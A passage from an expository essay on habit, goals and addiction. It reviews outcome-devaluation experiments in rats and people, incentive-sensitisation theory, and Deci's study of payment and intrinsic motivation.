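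All of this concerns things that an experimenter can show to a rat or hand to a child. Rigoli says that nobody has shown that an abstract end, such as being generous, can be learned in the same way, but suggests that people generalise. A boy whose family approves when he goes to religious services, wears traditional clothes and defers to his parents may come to value each of these things. His brain may then identify respect for tradition as what they have in common, and he may begin to pursue it in situations his family never thought of. This is plausible but speculative.

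Some indirect evidence suggests that such ends last. People acquire most of their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them as adults, and Rigoli takes this as a hint that acquired ends resist change later in life. But most adults still live among people who approve of the values they grew up with, so this doesn't show whether those values would last without that approval.

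A proper test for generosity would be difficult to run. Suppose a teacher has often praised a girl for sharing her lunch and lending her pens. An experimenter would want to know whether she is also generous in ways nobody has praised, and whether she stays generous after she has come to despise the teacher and no longer wants the praise. Even if both were true, learning might not be the reason she values generosity. Very young children help others spontaneously in every culture researchers have studied, so she may have cared about the other children from the start.

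## Habits that continue when the outcome has lost its value

A girl whose parents used to praise her for tidying her room may have come to value a tidy room, much as a rat can come to value a light. Or she may not value it, and tidy up only because coming home from school triggers the routine. Experimental psychologists would call that a habit. They test whether an animal is acting from habit by making the outcome of its action less valuable to it and seeing whether it continues.

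### The devaluation test

Anthony Dickinson and his colleague Christopher Adams developed the standard form of this test, outcome devaluation, around 1980. It has four steps:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. With no chance to press, the rat eats some pellets and then has an injection that makes it ill. (Other experimenters let the rat eat until it is full.) Control rats keep their taste for the pellets.
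3. The rat can press the lever again, but no pellets come. The experimenter compares its pressing with that of the controls, since all rats slow down when food stops arriving.
4. The lever delivers pellets again, which shows whether the rat has really gone off them.

The third step has to take place without pellets. If pellets came, an unpleasant taste would follow each press and discourage the next one, even in a rat that had never learned what the lever did. Without them, a rat that presses less than the controls must be using its existing knowledge that pressing brings pellets and that it no longer wants any.

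### Overtrained rats

Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, describes the experiments in which Adams varied the amount of training. In the best known, from 1982, every press earned a pellet, and rats earned either 100 or 500 pellets before some in each group became ill. In the test without pellets, the ill rats that had earned 100 pressed significantly less than their controls, while those that had earned 500 pressed about as much as theirs. When the pellets came back, the ill rats in both groups pressed less, so the heavily trained rats had been pressing for food they no longer wanted.

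Balleine found in 1992 that a rat may also keep pressing because it has not tasted the food since its level of hunger changed, and *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, by Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, confirmed this. But that does not explain why the two groups differed, because Adams made both averse to the pellets in the same way.

Repetition is not the whole explanation either. Adams trained other rats to press as often as the 500-pellet group, but gave them only 100 pellets. They became insensitive to devaluation if the training took ten days, but not if it took two. In another experiment, some rats that received many free pellets while the lever was out of reach also became insensitive, although they had pressed no more than a group that was still sensitive.

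The reward schedule also matters. In 1983 Dickinson and his colleagues let some rats earn a pellet after a varying number of presses, so that faster pressing brought more food. Others earned one for the first press after a varying interval, so that faster pressing brought hardly any more. After two sessions of 30 pellets each, only the rats on the interval schedule ignored the devaluation. One explanation is that an animal's behavior stays directed at a goal only while the animal can detect that what it gets depends on what it does. Nelson's own experiments fit this explanation. Rats became insensitive to devaluation as their pressing settled to a steady rate, but heavily trained rats were sensitive again after the schedule or the size of the reward changed.

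Experimenters can also keep the outcome attractive but change what the action does, a method called contingency degradation. In 1998 Dickinson and his colleagues trained rats to press two levers for pellets. They then added a sugar solution that arrived at intervals without any pressing, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever learned not to press the one that delayed the sugar, while rats that had earned 360 kept pressing it.

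Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained 27 mice to press for a flavoured drink, with either two or seven days on the final interval schedule. The briefly trained mice pressed less after drinking their fill of that flavour than after filling up on another, while the overtrained mice pressed about equally in both cases. When the drink came every 20 seconds unless a press restarted the clock, the overtrained mice pressed more and got less to drink than the briefly trained mice.

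Long training does not always have this effect. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats on two responses for the same reward, one moderately and one extensively, and devaluing the reward reduced both equally. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that even after at least 100 training sessions, rats worked less for alcohol if they had drunk some beforehand. Dickinson explains Colwill and Rescorla's result by arguing that having several responses and rewards keeps the connection between action and outcome noticeable. That is reasonable, but it means that overtraining reliably produces habits only in rather monotonous conditions.

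### The two-system account

Dickinson's theory describes two systems that control behavior, a goal system and a habit system. In the habit system, each reward strengthens a direct link between a situation and a response, but the link contains no information about the reward. The goal system mostly controls lever pressing early in training, and the habit system mostly controls it later.

Brain studies support this division. Rats with damage to the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, stay sensitive to devaluation despite long training. Damage to the inner part of the same structure, towards the back, makes rats insensitive. Manusky and colleagues restored sensitivity in overtrained mice by temporarily inhibiting the outer part. Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross restored it in overtrained rats by inactivating the infralimbic cortex, a region at the front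 of the brain. Overtrained rats evidently still know what pressing the lever produces, but this knowledge no longer controls their pressing.

### Attempts to overtrain people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues reported the same shift in people. Thirty-one volunteers in a brain scanner pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, some on one day and others on three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer found it pleasant. Afterwards the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing for it.

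In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues ran five experiments in which they tried to produce habits by overtraining. The last two closely copied Tricomi's.

| What people worked for | Number of people | Training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock to the wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise in one ear | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal |
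| Coins worth points | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per signal, in the same people |
| M&Ms and corn chips | 64 | about 1,900 or 8,600 presses |
| M&Ms and popcorn | 51 | about 2,100 or 11,400 presses |

In the first experiment, a picture on one side of the screen signalled a shock to the wrist on that side, which the person could prevent by pressing a pedal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist. People pressed 74% less for the disconnected wrist and 2% less for the other. Longer training made no reliable difference in this experiment or the others. In the last three, the evidence favoured "no effect" over "some effect" by about four to one. In the noise experiment, it very slightly favoured an effect, but people trained on 96 trials were no less flexible than people trained on four.

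People in these experiments still made some responses for outcomes they no longer wanted, especially snacks, but more training did not make such responses more common. More training did change how pressing felt in the popcorn experiment, where the three-day group agreed more strongly that they had pressed without having to consciously remember to. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* likewise found that repetition made responses feel more automatic without making people more likely to respond out of habit.

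Perhaps contingency degradation would reveal habits that devaluation had missed. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, tested this in three preregistered experiments with 50, 57 and 147 students. They measured contingency as the probability of a reward after a response minus its probability without one:

ΔP = P(reward | response) − P(reward | no response)

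During training, pressing a key earned coins 60% of the time and not pressing earned nothing, so ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, was +0.6. In the test, pressing still earned coins 60% of the time, but not pressing earned them 90% of the time. ΔP was therefore −0.3, and students would earn the most by not pressing. In the first and third experiments, each student trained for 24 two-minute blocks with one shape on the screen and six with another.

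In the first experiment, students responded in about 90% of one-second periods before the test. During the test, this fell to 38% for the heavily trained shape and 36% for the other. When Molinero and colleagues counted only each student's first test, they found weak evidence that overtraining had made people less flexible. They ran the third experiment with enough students to check this, and the effect did not appear.

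Some students did keep pressing, but they tended to be the ones who still thought that pressing produced the coins. They were still pursuing the coins and, like Pober's Homer, were acting on an out-of-date expectation.

### Goals that survive devaluation

Two later teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result, but they interpreted the failure differently. In both studies, most people in each training group kept pressing for the snack they were full of. Both teams concluded that one day of training on the task was enough to produce a habit, so further training could not make a difference.

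Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think that these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat it on the spot and could save it for later. Some may have stopped eating before they were full, because they were embarrassed or wanted to be done. Others may have pressed because they were bored. Smokers in another experiment kept working for cigarettes after smoking as much as they wanted, presumably because they knew they would want more in an hour or two.

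To rule out such motives, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that added to participants' pay. They trained 55 students for one day and 52 for three, then told them that gold would now reduce their pay. Both groups pressed far less for gold, and the size of the drop did not differ reliably between them.

A statistical analysis divided the students into 71 who adjusted strongly and 36 who adjusted weakly. The three-day group had 12 weak adjusters out of 52 students, compared with 24 out of 55 in the one-day group, which is the opposite of what we would expect if overtraining creates habits. Most of the weak adjusters still cut back somewhat, and a few counted as weak only because they had pressed too little at the start to cut back much.

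The students who adjusted less had also rated gold as less unpleasant after the announcement, as if they had not fully understood the announcement. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues then reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's studies and found that the people whose liking for the snack had fallen least were the least likely to cut back on pressing for it.

This is good evidence that leftover goals explain some apparent habits, but not that they explain all of them. The correlations between liking and pressing were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. The new experiment also changed two things at once, using money instead of food and an announcement instead of a full stomach, and an announcement may prompt people to think about what they are doing. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues had also predicted, wrongly, that all the students would form a single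 flexible group. Still, there is little reason to think that one day of training creates a full-strength habit, since under the same theory habits grow with practice.

### Habits under time pressure

Other experiments have found effects of overtraining in people, but only when they had very little time to respond. Robert Hardwick and his colleagues taught people which of four responses went with each picture, either in one session or over four days, and then swapped two of the responses. When people had between 300 and 600 milliseconds to prepare, those with more practice gave the old response by mistake more often than those with less. When they had longer, those with more practice made this mistake no more often than the others.

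David Luque and his colleagues found something similar after devaluation. Overtrained people chose correctly, but they took longer to abandon the old response when they had to respond within half a second. This delay disappeared when they had four seconds. De Wit and colleagues had added a speeded test to the popcorn experiment and found no effect of training, but they had allowed 800 milliseconds, which may have been too long.

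Yue Du and Adrian Haith suggest another reason why most experiments find little evidence of such habits in people. They think practice makes people quick to prepare a particular response but leaves them fairly free to decide whether to respond at all. For example, a habitual driver might reach for the gear lever in the wrong place in an unfamiliar car, but would not start driving just because he was sitting behind the wheel. Devaluation tests usually require people only to refrain from pressing, so on this view they would tend to miss the habit.

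These results are compatible with two systems if the goal system can usually overrule a habit when people have a moment to think. The devaluation test then cannot distinguish a strong habit from a weak capacity to overrule it because, as de Wit and colleagues point out, either could lead someone to go on responding.

Habits in daily life may be stronger than the ones experimenters create in three days. In one diary study, people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, and the slowest took 254. In a field experiment, people who said they had a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there even when it was stale, but did not do so in a meeting room. Nobody was rushing them, although they probably were not thinking much about the popcorn. A person could plausibly eat stale popcorn for two hours out of habit, but a pianist probably could not learn a new sonata that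 way, because she would have to keep noticing and correcting her mistakes.

### Whether a habit is a goal

An overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer likes, and even when pressing keeps sugar away. Its pressing no longer depends on what it believes pressing will bring. On the action-based definition, the rat therefore does not desire the pellets, and its pressing has continued without the goal of getting them.

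The rat might have acquired a new goal, pressing the lever. If so, it should learn something new to reach the lever, just as rats learn to press a lever to turn on a light. If it presses only when the lever is in front of it, there is no reason to think it has any goal.

Mill's purpose also persists without pleasure, but it can change its means, as when the pianist borrows a piano. A pianist with a purpose would also stop practising if a doctor convinced her that it was ruining her hands and would soon leave her unable to play. Someone with nothing more than a habit would carry on, at least until she stopped to think. (A purpose can include habits, of course. The pianist may sit down at eight automatically and then work on the sonata deliberately.)

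A habit and a purpose therefore look alike when the pleasure goes, and differ when the means change:

| | The outcome no longer pleases | The act no longer brings the outcome | Something blocks the usual means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire for pleasure | Stops | Stops | Finds another way, if pleasure is still on offer |
| Triggered habit | Continues | Continues | Repeats the old movement or does nothing |
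| Mill's purpose | Continues | Stops | Finds another way |

Rats and mice that continue in both of the first two situations have habits. The students in Molinero and colleagues' experiment stopped when pressing no longer paid, so most of them had a goal. But they still wanted the money, and the experiment did not test whether a goal can outlast its reward.

Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018), in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze*, came closer by combining devaluation with a change of means. They trained 24 rats to find chocolate pellets in a maze, always starting from the same arm. A rat might, for example, start in the south and turn left to reach food in the west. Then they started it from the north, with no pellets in the maze. A rat heading for the place where the food had been would now have to turn right, while one that had only learned a movement would turn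 left again and end up in the east.

Before one such test, each rat could eat as many chocolate pellets as it liked for an hour. Before another, it ate ordinary food instead. When the rats still wanted chocolate, 14 went to the old place and 10 repeated the old turn. When they were full of it, 6 went to the old place and 18 repeated the turn. More rats therefore used the fixed movement, rather than the flexible way of finding the food, once the food had lost its value.

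A rat that was deliberately avoiding the chocolate would also have gone to the opposite arm. Kosaki and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely, because the same rats had shown no strong preference for the old place when they wanted the chocolate. But each rat made only one choice in each condition, so the explanation is hard to rule out. In a second experiment, rats with damage to the hippocampus, which animals need for learning places, mostly repeated the turn whether or not they wanted the food. This supports the view that the turn was a habit.

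A rat would show a purpose in Mill's sense if it did not want the chocolate and still found a new way to it. Six rats went to the old place after eating their fill, but a rat choosing at random between two arms would do so half the time.

A better test would use people and take longer. Suppose volunteers are paid to water a school's seedlings every evening for three months by pressing a button on a pump. The pay then stops, and the experimenters follow the volunteers who say they no longer enjoy the watering or the thought of the plants doing well. For one group, the pump fails one evening, and they can water the plants only by carrying cans up from the basement. For another group, the pump works, but they read a notice that its water has become salty and is killing the seedlings.

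If the button was dead, volunteers acting only from habit would press it and go home, while volunteers with a purpose would carry the cans. If the button worked but they had read the notice, some of those acting from habit would still press it absent-mindedly, while those with a purpose would leave the pump alone. The experimenters would have to give the volunteers plenty of time, to avoid mistaking a slip for a habit. They would also have to convince the volunteers that nobody would find out what they did, as Batson did with sealed envelopes, because someone who wanted the school's good opinion would carry the cans too.

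## Compulsive excess and wanting without pleasure

Addiction may be the most familiar case of what Mill called hurtful excess, and habit explains only part of it. A man addicted to heroin has to raise money, find another dealer when his usual one disappears, and agree on a price. He keeps adapting his actions to get the drug, whereas an overtrained rat just repeats the same lever press for food it no longer likes. On the action-based definition, then, the man desires heroin. If he no longer enjoys it much, something other than pleasure may be keeping his desire strong.

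In 1993 Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, the psychologists who distinguished liking from wanting, proposed that drugs can lastingly strengthen wanting without strengthening liking. They called this incentive-sensitisation theory.

### How drugs could strengthen wanting

When incentive-sensitization theory was first proposed, most researchers thought that people start taking drugs for pleasure and continue to avoid withdrawal, the distress of stopping. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, write that this view didn't explain why people become addicted to nicotine, which gives little pleasure, or to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal. It also didn't explain why people relapse months or years after a detoxification programme, when their withdrawal is long over.

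Their own explanation has three steps:

1. Someone takes a drug repeatedly, with breaks in between. In some people, depending on such things as genes, hormones and past stress, each dose comes to release more dopamine, a chemical messenger, in brain regions involved in reward. Researchers call this increase sensitisation.
2. The brain stays sensitised for months or years after the person gives up the drug.
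3. Dopamine produces wanting, especially when the person meets a cue such as a pipe or a familiar street corner, but it does not produce pleasure. The cue therefore triggers a stronger urge than it used to, while the drug is no more enjoyable than before and may be less so.

Researchers already knew about sensitisation in the 1980s, but most believed that dopamine caused pleasure. If that were true, a sensitised user would enjoy the drug more and be content with less of it, which is not what happens in addiction.

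The urges come in bursts, when the person encounters a cue or vividly imagines taking the drug, and stress or excitement can make them stronger. They also depend on the surroundings. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight and begin to crave a cigarette towards the end, when they will soon be able to smoke.

Robinson and Berridge's theory is about people whose urges to take drugs persist even though they sincerely want to quit, not about all drug use. Between 25% and 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many people who misuse drugs in their twenties stop on their own in their thirties or forties.

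### Liking without wanting

To test whether dopamine produces pleasure, an experimenter needs a measure of liking that does not depend on what an animal seeks out. Berridge used facial reactions. Babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats make similar faces.

Experimenters used a toxin to destroy 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they licked their lips as usual when an experimenter put sugar solution in their mouths, which suggests they still enjoyed it. They could also still learn to find the taste disgusting. Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed such evidence in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, added a depletion study of their own, and concluded that dopamine is responsible for neither pleasure nor learning what is pleasant. When experimenters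 stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued food more keenly but showed no more liking for it.

In people, too, lowering dopamine reduces how much they say they want rewards, including drugs, but not how much they say they like them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson trace liking to smaller and more fragile brain systems than those that produce wanting.

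A rat's facial reactions are only indirect evidence of what it feels, but they are consistent with what the patients said. But the depleted rats and the apathetic patients liked things they did not want. To explain why a man pursues a drug he does not enjoy, the theory must also show that wanting can occur without liking.

### A lever that meant disgusting salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013), Mike Robinson (not Terry Robinson) and Berridge tested whether rats could want something that had only ever disgusted them. This is the salt experiment that seemed to conflict with Dickinson's theory.

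Twelve rats learned that when a metal lever slid out of one wall, a solution three times as salty as seawater would flow into their mouths through a tube. A lever in the opposite wall signaled that sugar solution would come, and a third lever signaled nothing. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

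After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters gave the rats injections that mimicked a severe lack of salt, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers with no salt or sugar. The rats had not yet tasted salt in their new state, but the first time the salt lever appeared, they went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, and they pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. The sugar lever and the third lever did not become more attractive.

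A rule that builds a cue's value only from past rewards cannot explain this, since everything the salt lever had ever brought was unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge use a model that adjusts the learned value r by a factor κ for the animal's present state. Leaving out a term for later rewards, it is:

value now = r + log κ

When the rat is in the same state as when it learned about the lever, κ is 1, so its logarithm is zero and the lever keeps its learned value. If that value is −2, the lever becomes attractive once κ exceeds about 7.4. The formula describes the switch well enough, but κ must be specific to salt, or the sugar lever would have become more attractive too.

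Dickinson's rats, by contrast, had to taste a reward in their new state before they changed how hard they worked for it. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the cue explains the difference. A lever that signals salt can become attractive in itself, but a rat deciding whether to repeat an action that used to bring salt relies on its memory of how good the salt was.

The experiment does not quite show wanting without pleasure. More than 80% of the rats made liking faces at the salt lever before any salt arrived. When they tasted the salt, most of their reactions were positive, though they showed some disgust. The rats may have felt something like the pleasure of imagining when they saw the lever, and Garson thinks this pleasure can sustain a desire. But the liking faces came near the end of each presentation, when the rats had already approached the lever, so pleasure may not have drawn them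 to it.

It is also unclear how much the result depends on dopamine. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to wanting, did not change animals' appetite for salt. The experiment measured appetite for salt, not attraction to a cue, so the two results can both be right, but it is evidence against the view that all wanting depends on dopamine in that region.

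### A rod that gave shocks

Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, made rats want a metal rod that kept giving them painful shocks. Whenever a rat was within two centimetres of the rod, a laser activated neurons in its central amygdala. This region helps to give both rewards and threats their importance.

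Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice and then kept as far away as they could. Many of them heaped bedding over it, as rats do with things that threaten them. The stimulated rats touched the rod about five times in the first session, seven times in the second and eight in the third, and about two-thirds of them chewed it. When the experimenters put a barrier in front of the rod, these rats repeatedly climbed over it. In a different box, they worked to hear a sound they had learned to associate with the rod.

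Pleasure from the laser probably doesn't explain why the rats put up with the shocks, because only 4 of 19 rats worked reliably for the laser alone, and those four were no more attracted to the rod than the others. The rats did not chew an identical rod with no current in it, so the laser probably didn't just make them chew whatever was in front of them. They still flinched at each shock, and in another experiment the same stimulation made rats more afraid of a tone that signalled shocks, which suggests that the laser did not dull the pain. However, Warlow and colleagues accept that a few of the rats may have had some pain relief in the mouth, since the three that worked hardest for the laser also chewed the rod most.

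The rats did not seem to be seeking the shocks. They sniffed the rod closely and sometimes held back a paw, as if to avoid touching it, before getting too close. This is good evidence that an animal can be strongly drawn to something that gives it no pleasure, but not that the attraction can last. When the experimenters switched the laser off, seven of eight rats touched the rod less than half as often as the day before, and the rats began to bury it.

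### Patients on dopamine medication

Doctors have accidentally produced new wants in people while treating Parkinson's disease with drugs that replace or imitate dopamine. Without medication, patients are less likely than other people to misuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions such as compulsive gambling. Up to 45% of those who take drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors may have strong new urges. Some begin to compulsively gamble, shop, binge on food or pursue sex.

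Other patients crave L-dopa, a medicine that the brain converts into dopamine. They take far more than their doctors prescribed, and some visit several neurologists for extra prescriptions. Early reports suggested that they craved it only as the last dose wore off, but later studies found that the craving could continue, and even grow, just after a dose, which is hard to explain as an escape from withdrawal. These patients do not necessarily like L-dopa more than other patients do. In one brain-scanning study, patients reported a more compulsive desire for the medicine when it released more dopamine, but dopamine release was unrelated to how much they liked it.

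The new wants often settle on one thing. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, describe a woman with Parkinson's disease who received electrical brain stimulation as well as L-dopa. In the first weeks she was euphoric, fell in love with two neurologists and tried to kiss people. Later her excitement narrowed to a lasting addiction to shopping. Nobody knows why one patient shops and another gambles, though uncertainty may make gambling more attractive. Rats are drawn more strongly to a cue followed by food half the time than to one always followed by food.

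These cases show more directly than the rat experiments that a change in dopamine can give people strong new wants. They do not show that people have these wants without pleasure, because a patient who likes L-dopa no more than other patients do may still like it, and gamblers presumably enjoy winning.

### The weaker case for opioids

Most of the early evidence for the theory came from cocaine and amphetamine, which act strongly on dopamine. Critics doubt that the theory applies to heroin and other opioids. Two scanning studies found no rise in dopamine when people who had been dependent on heroin for about ten years received heroin or a related drug, even though the heroin made them euphoric. Euphoria without a rise in dopamine supports the claim that dopamine is not pleasure, but it is hard to reconcile with a theory in which dopamine drives addiction.

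Robinson and Berridge reply that these people were taking methadone, a long-acting opioid, and were scanned only 24 hours after their last dose. In animals, tolerance can hide sensitisation for days or weeks after heavy use. Two other studies found that opioids raised dopamine, one in healthy volunteers and people dependent on alcohol, and the other in people who had used opioids without becoming dependent. A third study found a possible fall in dopamine.

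Robinson and Berridge know of no experiment on whether repeated opioid use sensitises the dopamine system in people. They also acknowledge that people dependent on heroin release less dopamine than usual in response to a stimulant, which suggests the opposite. Robinson and Berridge rely partly on a study in which heroin users' brains reacted more to pictures of drugs than to pictures of food, while other people's brains reacted more to food. The study fits the theory, but anyone who had learned to value heroin highly for its pleasure might react the same way.

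Animal experiments give the theory better support. In one, some rats could take fentanyl, an opioid, throughout six-hour sessions, while others could take it for only five minutes in every half-hour. The rats with interrupted access took less fentanyl in total but became more motivated to get it, and for longer. If the rats had mainly been trying to escape withdrawal, those that took more should have been more motivated. With heroin, however, rats with interrupted access took more of the drug in total, so the comparison is less informative.

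### Relief from withdrawal and misery

The older theory is that addicted people take drugs for relief. This suits a psychological hedonist, since relief is a kind of freedom from pain. The best-known form of the theory is opponent-process theory, in which a drug first causes a pleasant reaction and the brain then counters it with an unpleasant one. With repeated use, the unpleasant reaction becomes stronger and lasts longer, so the drug feels less good, stopping feels worse, and the person takes more to feel normal.

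Robinson and Berridge, whose own theory is a rival to this one, agree that many people take drugs for this reason but deny that it is the main cause of addiction. If it were, they argue, relieving the distress would end the addiction. They cite a study in which cocaine users had fairly mild and brief withdrawal, with no lasting disturbance of mood over 28 days. Some heavy drinkers also go on enjoying alcohol without much withdrawal. When withdrawal does lead to drug use, this may be partly because it makes cues more attractive, as hunger does with the smell of bread.

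These arguments work well against explanations that appeal to withdrawal, but less well against those that appeal to misery in general. A woman may drink because she is lonely, and she will still be lonely long after her body has recovered from alcohol. The hedonist can also say of her, as of Mill's drinker, that she drinks to quiet an unpleasant craving.

That reply faces the problem Butler raised about pleasure. If the craving hurts because the woman wants a drink and does not have one, she must already want the drink. One could try to separate the desire for relief from the desire for the drink by imagining a pill that ended the craving at once but had none of the effects of alcohol. A woman who wanted only relief would be as content with the pill as with the drink. But a woman who wanted the drink itself might also choose the pill, because she wanted to stop drinking, so her choice would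 be hard to interpret.

### Habit and the urge to act

Edwin Guthrie, an early theorist of habit, once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking. The visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He always smoked after eating, and had lit a cigarette without noticing.

Relapses like Guthrie's happen when people are not paying attention, but many people relapse after a struggle in which they think about little else. An analysis of many studies found that a one-unit rise in measures of craving and responses to cues was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse. Some habit theorists have therefore proposed that addictive habits have a special "Must Do!" quality. If this means that the person feels a strong pull towards taking the drug, the explanation is much the same as Robinson and Berridge's. If it means something more like a tic,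 it does not explain how people manage to find the drug.

Robinson and Berridge also object to how researchers identify habits. An animal that keeps working for a devalued outcome may be acting from habit, or it may feel an intense, cue-triggered pull towards something it no longer likes. The devaluation test alone cannot distinguish the two. Adding a barrier could help, since the rats that climbed over one to reach the shock rod were not repeating a practised movement.

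### Choice and compulsion

Other theorists think addicted people choose drugs much as they choose anything else. They can point out that people with addictions sometimes resist temptation, choose when to use, and cut down for a while in response to threats or incentives. Some treatment programmes use this responsiveness by giving patients vouchers or cash for drug-free urine tests. The many people who stop using drugs in their thirties or forties without treatment also seem to have had some control.

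The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2017) explains such choices by impulsiveness, a tendency to switch from a better, later option to a worse, earlier one as both draw near. Suppose the value of a reward is its size divided by one plus the delay in hours. A woman is choosing between a drink at eight this evening, a reward of size 4, and a clear head at eight tomorrow morning, a reward of size 10. At eight this morning the value of the drink is 4/13, or 0.31, and that of the clear head is 10/25, or 0.40, so she resolves not to drink. At eight this evening the value of the drink is 4 and that of the clear head is only 10/13, or 0.77, so she now prefers the drink.

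Impulsiveness can explain why she breaks her resolution and regrets it the next day, even if her dopamine system has not changed. Ainslie complains that explanations from habit and incentive salience (Robinson and Berridge's term for this kind of wanting) extend laboratory findings too far. But his own account works only if the drink is worth something to her. If she got no pleasure, relief or other reward from it, its value would be zero at every delay, and bringing it closer would make no difference. Choice theory therefore explains harmful persistence better than persistence without reward.

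Robinson and Berridge accept that addicted people make choices. They use "motivational compulsion" to mean a desire so strong that it distorts a person's choices. He may resist it many times, and respond to punishments and rewards, but he is likely to give in eventually. They compare it to starvation, which makes people dream of food and find it nearly impossible to refuse. They distinguish this from compulsion in Aristotle's sense, in which a person contributes nothing to what happens, as when a wind carries him off. Hardly anyone thinks that addiction is compulsive in Aristotle's sense.

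Occasional resistance is weaker evidence of self-control than it seems. If a man has ten urges a day and resists each with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, an observer who watched him for an hour would probably conclude that he could control himself. But his chance of resisting every urge for 30 days is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

A choice theorist could accept all this and say that Robinson and Berridge have only described a very strong desire. Whether to call that desire "compulsive" is then mostly a question of wording, but the two sides still disagree about whether its strength depends on what the person expects to get from the drug.

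### Expecting no pleasure at all

Garson thinks the neuroscience is weaker evidence against psychological hedonism than some philosophers suppose. He grants that some Parkinson's patients seem to want more L-dopa although they do not greatly enjoy it, and that they may know this. But he thinks hedonism would be decisively refuted only by a case in which someone strongly wanted something while believing it would bring no pleasure at all. He reports, on Berridge's authority, that there seemed to be no well-documented case of this kind.

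Garson wrote that in 2016, and the evidence in the 2024 review includes no such case. The review includes a ten-year study of drinkers, in which those who developed an alcohol disorder came to want alcohol more while their liking for it "remained high and stable". They could therefore still expect plenty of pleasure from drinking. Robinson and Berridge think that a few users may get no significant pleasure from drugs they still want. They say only that wanting something one does not like at all may be possible in a few extreme human cases.

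Some older experiments also come close to showing wanting without pleasure. Cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too small to feel or to measurably affect the heart. They said that both buttons were worthless, and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users likewise worked for a dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo, but not for an actual placebo.

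These people expected no pleasure from what they were working for, but as far as they could tell, they did not strongly want it either. On the action-based definition, they did not desire cocaine or morphine at that moment, because they did not believe their actions would bring any. The experiments show that a drug can guide what people do without their noticing, but they do not include the kind of person Garson asks for, who knows what he wants and expects no pleasure from it.

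Even without such a person, the evidence makes psychological hedonism less plausible. If people wanted drugs only for the pleasure or relief they expected, their wanting should rise and fall with those expectations. But the drinkers' wanting rose while their liking stayed the same. To explain this, the hedonist would have to show that the drinkers had come to expect more relief.

Reinforcement hedonism is harder to test with this evidence, because it allows wanting to grow faster than pleasure and requires only that a desire fade once no pleasure is associated with it. The rats at the shock rod had apparently lost all pleasure in what they pursued, but a laser kept renewing their attraction. People with addictions can feel urges for years without such a stimulus, but most of them still get some pleasure from the drug or from thinking about it.

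## What people do when payment or prizes stop

Researchers can pay people to do something and then stop paying them, which is easier than taking away the pleasure people get from a drug or from playing the piano. On a simple theory of reward, people should do more of the activity while they are paid and then return to their earlier level. Some do, but others end up doing less than before they were paid, and others keep doing more.

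### Puzzles and felt-tip pens

In *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), the psychologist Edward Deci reported an experiment in which 24 students came to three sessions to assemble puzzle pieces into various shapes. In the middle of each session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. The students could keep working on the puzzles, read magazines or do whatever they liked, and an observer secretly timed how long they spent on them. In the second session, half of the students earned a dollar for each puzzle they solved. In the third, that half learned that there was no money left to pay them.

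These are the average numbers of seconds, out of 480, that the students spent on the puzzles while they were alone:

| | Before payment | During payment | After payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in the second session | 248 | 314 | 199 |
| Never paid | 214 | 206 | 242 |

By the end, the paid students spent about 50 seconds less on the puzzles than they had at the start, while the others spent 28 seconds more. This is weak evidence because the difference was only marginally significant and the two groups had already differed by 34 seconds before anyone was paid. When other researchers repeated the experiment, also with 24 students, both groups spent less time on the puzzles as the sessions went on. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019), in *Beyond Reinforcement*, admire Deci's paper but think a journal would very likely reject it today.

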